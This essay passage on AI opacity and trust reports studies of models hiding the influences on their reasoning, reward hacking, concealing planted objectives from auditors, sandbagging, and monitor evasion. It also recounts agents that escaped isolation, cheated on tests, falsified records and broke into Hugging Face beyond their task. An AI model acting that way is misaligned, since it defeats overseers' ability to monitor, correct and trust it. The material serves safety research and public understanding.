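Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text showed what determines the answer, developers could read it, and opacity would matter much less.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked each question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

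Researchers trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, its written reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning looks more informative in a larger study. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases, and someone who also read the reasoning would have missed it in about one in eight. The two studies used different models and may have counted different things as acknowledgment, so neither study's figures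 apply to reasoning models in general.

People can also leave out the real cause when they explain a choice, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. This matters more with a model if its makers use its written reasoning as a safety check.

### Can auditors find a fault that someone has planted?

Researchers can measure how well an inspection works by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had made up these biases, one of which was to give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it was unsuitable. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

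Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, failed to find it.

The result fits the view that inside access matters, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team without access still had a one in four chance of being that team. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases, and finding a document that explains a model's behaviour is different from understanding the model's internal workings.

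Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to solving it. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on this puzzle, so they might do worse on a new one.

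A broader test was less favourable to interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

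With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, and raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model being investigated. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. One problem was misleading output, which could send the investigator after faults that weren't there.

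On the easiest group, chat alone missed 59.8% of cases. Adding the inside tools cut that by 6.7 percentage points, a net gain of about one in nine of the missed cases. That is close to the 10% of faults caught by the weak inspection considered earlier. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

The way researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published sets of test models and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that converts a model's intermediate activity into words, worked better on the less damaged models, so tests on damaged models may understate how well it works. But training a model on one narrow behaviour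 can leave obvious traces in its internal activity, which would make the fault too easy to find. Success rates on planted faults may therefore underestimate or overestimate success rates on real ones.

Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two after the rules allowed them to train the models further. Coin tosses would average two and a half. Training on one correct example brought out the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it removed underperformance more reliably than it detected it.

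Auditors do much better when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. Alone, the AI auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts per model. The researcher found those examples by reading the most suspicious transcripts, without looking at the models' weights.

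### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

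*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 later took part in the attack.

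The explanation for the attack changed within a month. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Wijk and colleagues drew on the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

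That is a fuller account of motive than investigators get for many break-ins by humans, but it has gaps. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to notice. More than 7% of the records contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the written reasoning may also have left out some of what drove the agents.

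The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. Opacity matters most for that question, because reading the agents' messages can show what they were trying to do but not why training had made them willing to do it.

Much of the failure had little to do with opacity. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the agents' activity was readable enough to raise an alarm, but the company hadn't applied those safeguards.

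Written reasoning may become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, Astra underperformed on purpose without being caught.

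OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But fewer flags are less reassuring if the monitors have become worse at noticing misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 80 of 100 bad actions by one model and 40 of 100 by the next, flags would also fall by half. OpenAI doesn't claim this happened, and it cites other tests in which Astra did better. Still, as a model becomes harder to monitor, its makers have to rely more on other evidence that it is safe.

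### Harm from programs that people could read

Some of the worst harm from automated decisions has come from very simple programs. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt would have averaged her A$26,000 over the whole year and counted A$1,000 as income for each fortnight she was on benefits. She would then have had to prove that she hadn't been overpaid.

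In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can see the mistake, but understanding a program protects people only if someone who understands it can also stop it. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, yet officials went ahead and the scheme ran for years.

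A readable method can also fail quickly and in public. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams in England, the exam regulator set school-leavers' grades with a statistical formula that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. The regulator published its method on results day, and the government abandoned the grades four days later. Publication made the formula easier to criticise, but it probably mattered more that the formula angered hundreds of thousands of students on the same morning. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received their letters one at a time, and many assumed the mistake was their own.

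These cases show that a system can be unsafe even when people can follow how it works, but they don't show that opacity is harmless. If a neural network had treated the student the same way, her lawyer would have had a harder time working out why.

### Opaque systems with good records

The strongest evidence in favour of an opaque system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. It assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a program rated each scan for risk, and usually one radiologist read it, or two if the rating was high.

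Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is how many women develop cancer between screenings, since screening missed some of those cancers. In results published in 2026, that rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

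The women didn't need an explanation of the network to benefit from it. But the trial tested it together with radiologists, who still looked at every scan. Its results also might not hold in a country with different scanners, as Zech and colleagues' Indiana finding shows.

Driverless cars have a good safety record, even without a driver to correct them. Those run by the taxi company Waymo rely heavily on neural networks, and nobody can fully explain what those networks do. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. In 2025, they reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

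Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of the data because American regulators require companies to report such crashes. The distance was also too short to learn much about deaths. American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights in many parts of the city at once and blocked the roads, a failure that nobody could have predicted from counts of ordinary crashes.

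Each system does one kind of task, and outsiders can count the results. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose agent, because it does too many different things for one count to cover.

### What a list of failures can't show

These cases are known because someone found a fault or measured a success and published it. They can show that a kind of fault exists, but not how common it is. This is clearest with AuditBench, where researchers planted a hidden behaviour in all 56 models, so the set can't be used to estimate how many ordinary models have one.

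Counting the known failures of opaque and readable systems wouldn't help much either, because the counts depend on which faults are found and reported. Suppose there are 1,000 systems of each kind, and 50 of each have a serious fault. Investigators find 40 of the faults in the readable systems but only 15 in the opaque ones, which are harder to examine. The readable systems would then appear more dangerous. Now suppose newspapers report every fault found in the opaque systems but only one in five of those found in the readable ones. The public would hear of 15 opaque failures and 8 readable ones, and would conclude that the opaque systems are more dangerous.

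Companies also have reasons not to publicise their failures. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that when they wrote about Hugging Face, they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A complete log would at least show how often agents misbehave in a given number of runs.

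To find out whether opacity itself leads to harm, researchers would have to choose systems before anyone knew which had failed, match opaque ones with comparable readable ones, and search both groups equally hard for faults. The pneumonia project came closest to this, on a small scale, because its models learned the same task from the same patients. The readable models had the asthma fault, and the opaque network very probably had it too. In that comparison, opacity didn't make the fault more likely, but it would have made it much harder to find before a patient died.

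## Does unease change with the risk or with the presentation?

Opaque systems sometimes hide serious faults, but people could be uneasy about them for other reasons. Experiments can separate these causes by changing a system's presentation but not its accuracy, or its accuracy but not its presentation. In the sketch *U* = *a* + *bR* + *dF*, the first kind of experiment measures *d*, the effect of presentation on unease, and the second measures *b*, the effect of risk.

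A value of *b* above zero would not by itself show that people's unease is well judged. If a system's error rate rises from 10% to 50% and people become only slightly warier, their unease rises with the risk, but too little to protect them. Almost all of these experiments measure trust, or willingness to use or pay for a system, rather than fear. The stakes are usually a few cents or an imaginary investment, so the results apply best to ordinary mistakes by ordinary tools.

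### A face, a name and a tone of voice

Designers often give chatbots human names, faces and manners. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied whether this affects how risky people think a chatbot's advice is. They built eight versions of a simulated AI financial adviser, which differed in image (a picture of a computer or a photograph of a person), name ("bot#156" or "David") and writing style (procedural or friendly). Each of the 1,256 participants, most of them American, asked one version for advice on investing their savings. They then rated, on 7-point scales, how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

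The friendly style raised the average rating for human-likeness from 3.71 to 4.00, and the photograph raised it from 3.75 to 3.95. The name made no difference. None of these changes had a detectable effect on trust.

Reani and colleagues still conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but they base this on differences between participants, not between designs. Each extra point of human-likeness that a participant saw in the adviser went with 0.218 points more trust in its competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a 0.07-point reduction in perceived risk for each point of human-likeness. But among participants who trusted the adviser's competence equally, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Overall, people who found the adviser more human thought its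 advice slightly riskier, by 0.084 points for each point of human-likeness.

Correlations like these can't show what causes what, since some people may give high ratings to everything. The design's possible effect is also tiny. Switching from the most machine-like version to the most human-like one raised human-likeness by 0.57 points. Even if trust works the way Reani and colleagues describe, that switch would lower perceived risk through trust by about 0.04 points on a 7-point scale.

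Earlier experiments found effects in both directions. Reani and colleagues describe one in which gambling machines with human eyes made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. In another, about banking, perceived risk did not rise or fall steadily as the agent looked more human. A gambling machine's odds don't depend on whether it has eyes, so these results count against tracking. They also suggest that *d* has no fixed sign, because the same face can reduce one person's unease and increase another's.

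### Explanations that reassure too much

Explanations have a more consistent and more worrying effect than faces. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a program that recommends food. Some saw no explanation for its recommendations, some saw a real one, and some saw a sentence worded like an explanation that contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

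Cadario and colleagues' study of skin cancer advertisements supports the same conclusion with far more people. The advertisements drew more clicks when they briefly described how the app worked. But those descriptions gave some information, which can be a fair reason to trust a firm.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) removed that ambiguity by keeping a model's predictions identical while varying whether people could see how it calculated them. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps, the researchers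 thought, because the extra information overloaded them.

Doctors in the pneumonia project could catch the faulty asthma rule only because they could read the model, but they could also study its rules before anyone used them. A person pricing apartments has to spot the mistake while also doing the task. Removing opacity may therefore help a model's inspectors more than its users.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked at why explanations might backfire. In their experiment, 200 people sorted items by price with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

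Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of these were linked to more switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on switches to right answers. They assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so the evidence linking those two to mistakes is correlational, as it is in the financial adviser study.

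Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with chatbots in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People overestimated how often a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

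Length is a sensible clue to whether a person knows a subject. Someone who can talk for ten minutes about a tax rule has usually studied it, because someone who hasn't will run out of things to say. A language model can write as much about a rule it has made up as about a real one, so the length of its answer is a nearly useless clue.

But explanations don't always change how people feel about AI. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students AI recommendations for business decisions, such as whom to hire. Half saw a brief recommendation, and half saw the same one with six to eight bullet points of reasons. The reasons slightly reduced the students' sense that the decision was their own (from 3.84 to 3.73 on a 5-point scale), but afterwards the two groups felt much the same about working with AI. Most of these students used AI every day or every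 week, and reading a few reasons may not have been enough to change an attitude based on so much experience.

Margondai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. This result would fit the view that explanations lower unease without helping people see where the danger is. If a user accepts 60% of a program's advice and an explanation raises that to 70% for right and wrong advice alike, whether her decisions get better or worse depends on whether the program is more accurate than she is.

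### What happens when people see mistakes

The best-known experiments on performance are in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also watched it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

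This fits neither explanation of unease well. The participants responded to mistakes, which are real evidence of risk, so their unease was not fixed in advance. But many of them chose the alternative to the model, even though the model made fewer mistakes and was therefore the safer choice.

Their reaction would be easier to defend if the failure were the only evidence available. A person who makes a mistake may have been tired or may learn from it, while a program that isn't updated will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions return, so one failure can reveal more about a program than about a person. But participants who had seen the model win over a whole series of forecasts already had better evidence than any single mistake could give them.

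In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI tool's error rate and kept the rest of the tool the same. They showed 577 American adults a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched it attempt ten tasks and was randomly assigned to see it fail one, three or five times.

Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best if they bid what using the tool is worth to them. If they expect it to keep failing at the same rate and don't mind a small gamble, that is 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success.

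| Failures seen in ten tasks | Value of one attempt | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less for the tool when it failed more often, so their reliance on it tracked its risk. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst versions, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. Compared with its value, people underbid for all three versions, and by far the most for the most reliable one.

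The standard may be too strict, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. If they expected their instructions to work only 60% of the time, the three values would be 27, 21 and 15 cents. The first bid would then be exactly right, and people would be paying 6 cents too much for a tool that fails half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people react too weakly to differences in risk, but it doesn't show whether they trust the good tool too little or the bad one too much.

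Dietvorst's participants seem to have reacted too strongly to mistakes, and these participants too weakly. The two groups had different tasks and different choices. Someone choosing between a model and a person may reject the model over a small loss of confidence, whereas someone setting a price can lower it by a cent or two.

### Hundreds of studies of aversion

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool much of the research on whether people prefer humans to AI. Both report Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and a negative *d* here means people favoured the human. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means a random person rating a human would give a higher score than a random person rating an AI about 64% of the time. At −0.21 the figure is 56%, and at zero it is 50%.

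In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they both see it as more capable than humans and think the task doesn't call for personal treatment. People favoured AI in studies that met both conditions (*d* = 0.27) and humans in the rest (*d* = −0.50).

In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues split the studies at the middle rating for capability and at the middle rating for personal treatment. The four averages show something that the headline result hides:

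| Need for personal treatment | AI seems more capable | AI seems less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Higher | −0.36 | −0.40 |

Capability made a difference of 0.90 for impersonal tasks and 0.04, or practically none, for personal tasks. The difference for personal tasks was again close to zero in another analysis that left out eight extreme results.

If capability were a proxy for safety, this would mean that people respond strongly to risk in some settings and ignore it in others. MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, gives predicting a product's sales as an example of an impersonal task and diagnosing skin cancer as an example of a personal one. The difference in response would then look perverse, because a wrong diagnosis is far more dangerous than a wrong sales forecast.

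However, nobody measured how often these systems were wrong. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting. How capable a program seems may not match how often it fails. The coders may also share the participants' attitudes. If coders rate an AI judge as less capable because they dislike the idea of one, the analysis partly relates one attitude to another. The result is good evidence that unease depends on *perceived* performance, but much weaker evidence that it depends on risk.

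Some of the aversion may come from wanting to be treated as an individual rather than from a judgement about risk. In MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), Lu, one of the researchers, says people have a psychological need to be recognised as unique individuals. A patient who wants a doctor to know her may choose the doctor even if she accepts that the program makes fewer mistakes.

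Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a smaller average aversion (*d* = −0.21). The average was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 where it performed equally well and −0.11 where it performed better. This is some of the best evidence that aversion varies with the AI's performance, although more than half of the results came from studies that did not clearly compare the AI's performance with the human's, and the studies differed in other ways too.

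In this comparison, people also seem to need an extra reason to accept an AI. They preferred the human when the AI was only as good, but when the AI was better, the remaining aversion was small enough to be due to chance. In the sketch's terms, *b* is above zero, and so is *a*, the unease people bring to any machine.

The two meta-analyses contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative responses. Only 13 of the 440 results in the second analysis involved robots, and the kind of robot probably matters, since one that brings drinks to a table has little in common with one that drives a car. The disagreement makes it hard to claim that a physical body generally makes people uneasy.

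Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion had shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years. Judgements of competence changed the most. In studies published from 2020 on, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans on average, but still felt slightly worse about it. People may therefore remain somewhat wary of an AI even when they judge that it works well.

The decline in aversion fits the idea that unease tracks risk, because AI became more accurate over those years. It also fits growing familiarity, which could reduce aversion even if AI had not improved. Part of the original aversion may have come from the study methods, since the effects were smaller in more realistic studies. The studies in both analyses date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could break into another company's computers. Those studies measured attitudes to programs that recommend films,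 read scans or screen job applicants.

### Guessing what a language model can do next

All these experiments leave out how people estimate a system's risk. People have to make that estimate before they can respond to the risk, and they have usually seen only a few of the system's answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make it for language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

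The researchers asked each participant how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed the participant how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 sets that range from law and economics to logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't change their estimate for an arithmetic question, though a wrong answer about chemistry did change it for a question on metabolism. The changes followed a pattern that a small language model could learn. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, the model identified the pair that had about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that people would revise their estimate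 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, which resembles the strong reaction to mistakes that Dietvorst and his colleagues found.

People's inferences would work well if language models were like students. A student who can work out how a rise in income affects saving can also subtract. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, answered the economics question correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. It correctly answered a question about which position each player had in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical one. It correctly identified what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but not which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In each case, seeing the right answer made people more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

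A more capable model can be more dangerous for this reason. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user quickly learns to give the first model only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. When she sees the second solve a hard calculus problem, she gives it all her mathematics. If she asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it can answer every question the first model can.

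The researchers compared eight models to see whether this happens in practice. They estimated how confident people would be in each model's answer to a question, then checked whether the answer was right. When a wrong answer counted as much as missing a right one, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, did best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

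That reversal is the study's most striking claim, but the evidence for it is weak. The scores differ by 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain the order. The confidence figures also came from the small language model that had learned people's pattern, not directly from people. It is safer to conclude from the scores that people who had seen one answer could not tell where any of the eight models would fail. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given a model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. This was about the same for all eight models.

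Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models, which answer far more of these questions correctly. Related experiments support the general idea. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and that they overestimate its performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people project themselves onto language models, and describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that questions difficult for humans are also difficult for a language model.

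Bonezzi and colleagues found that people project themselves onto human decision-makers more than onto algorithms. A chatbot may fall in between, because it answers in the first person and in ordinary language, so a user may treat it more like a colleague than a scoring formula.

Anthis and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Some of their participants saw the diagram tool fail at the simplest diagrams, which a person would find easy, and others saw it fail at the most complex ones. If people assume that anyone who fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one, the failures on simple diagrams should have been more alarming. But the two groups' average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups did differ in how useful they expected AI in general to be, so failures on simple diagrams may have affected people's opinions without affecting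 what they would pay.

The pattern of failures in that experiment was easy to spot because the tool failed at one end of the range and succeeded at the other. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with unhuman weaknesses as long as they can learn what those weaknesses are. Calculators, for example, don't frighten people, even though they multiply better than anyone and can't understand a sentence. It is much harder to learn the weaknesses of a language model that fails on one question about a football match and succeeds on a nearly identical one.

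### False alarm and false comfort

Judging machines by human standards can produce both kinds of mistake at once. Suppose someone gives an assistant 1,000 questions, half of which look easy to her and half hard, and she has time to check only the answers to the hard ones. The assistant gets 100 wrong. If it is a person, perhaps 90 of the errors are on the hard questions, so she catches 90 and misses 10. If it is a language model whose errors are unrelated to how hard a question looks to her, 50 are on the hard questions and 50 on the easy ones, so she misses 50. The number of checks that find nothing also rises, from 410 to 450.

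In this example, the false comfort grows much more than the false alarm. Real models' mistakes are at least somewhat related to difficulty, so the true effect is probably smaller. Once she knew that her sense of difficulty was a poor guide to the model's mistakes, she could avoid most of the effect by checking a random sample of easy questions.

Whether people trust a program too little or too much seems to depend on what they have in front of them. Seeing an error can turn them against a program that is still better than the alternative, and when a task feels personal, they may give the program's ability almost no weight. A long answer, a list of reasons or one impressive success can make them trust a program where it fails. The evidence of too much trust mostly involves people who already use a system, while the evidence of too little mostly involves people deciding whether to use one.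 The same person could therefore be too wary of a medical program at first and come to trust it too much after several appointments.

We can learn little from these experiments about the danger of hidden faults, because participants could respond only to mistakes they saw or heard about. A model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears would look exactly like a safe one. If people's unease depended only on performance, they would be equally calm about both. Only the unease they bring to any machine, *a* in the sketch, would make them cautious, and it would make them just as cautious about the safe model.

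## Do people who know more about AI worry less?

Most participants in the experiments on trust and aversion were members of the public with no special knowledge of AI. If unease came only from ignorance, it should fade as people learn more about AI, and those who understand it best should be the most eager to use it.

Most people expect those who know more about AI to worry less about it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel surveyed 301 online participants. About 64% thought that people who know more about AI want to use it more, and 17% thought they want to use it less. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers. The studies that followed mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more.

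### Less knowledge, more use and more fear

Tully and colleagues gave people one of two multiple-choice tests on AI instead of asking them how much they knew. For the first, they drafted 47 questions about where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires, and kept 25 after consulting data scientists and programmers. For the second, two chatbots each wrote one question for each of 17 skills from an existing list, and the researchers chose between the two.

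In one study, 234 undergraduates took the longer test and read a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its work unchanged). Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each extra right answer, so a student who got ten more right would give a rating about half a point lower.

The pattern also appeared among 1,006 people chosen to resemble the American population, who said whether a human or an AI should do tasks such as making up a funny story. Good students' preference for writing their own essays therefore probably doesn't fully explain it. In a third study, people who knew less about AI had used it more often over the previous six months, even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge.

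Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When a program tells jokes, people who can't see how it could do so without a sense of humour are amazed and want to use it, while those who know it is matching patterns are less impressed. The last study supports this explanation. People who knew less were keener than those who knew more to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, but the reverse was true for related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet.

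If this is right, opacity attracts some of the people we might expect it to frighten. But seeing AI as magical probably explains only part of the link between knowledge and preference. In the representative sample, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point drop in preference for AI, and seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 points of that drop. None of these studies tested whether teaching people about AI changed their views.

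Another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, also measured fear. People rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, make them lose their humanity or stop them connecting with each other. Those who knew less were *more* afraid. The average differences between two people five right answers apart on the 17-question test were:

| Rating, on a 7-point scale | Person who knows less, compared with person who knows more |
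|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI products | 0.20 higher |
| Seeing AI as magical | 0.65 higher |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | 0.45 higher |
| Belief that AI can do various tasks | 0.35 lower |

The results give weak support to the idea that people fear AI because they know little about it. Test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variance in fear. A short test measures knowledge imperfectly, so the true link may be stronger, but most of the differences in fear within this sample must have come from something else.

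The same people can accept AI more and fear it more because they decide whether to use a chatbot based on what it can do for them now, while their fear is about what AI will do to everyone. Their refusing to use it would hardly change that, and many people who worry about climate change drive to work for the same reason. The acceptance score also included a question about whether AI would profoundly change daily life, and a frightened person could easily say yes to that.

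People who know a great deal about AI can also fear it without avoiding it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25%, yet their companies continue to build AI. They may believe that rivals would build it anyway. Avoidance is therefore a poor measure of fear. A researcher who measured fear by avoidance would have concluded from Tully and colleagues' data that knowledge makes people more afraid.

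### What experts and the public disagree about

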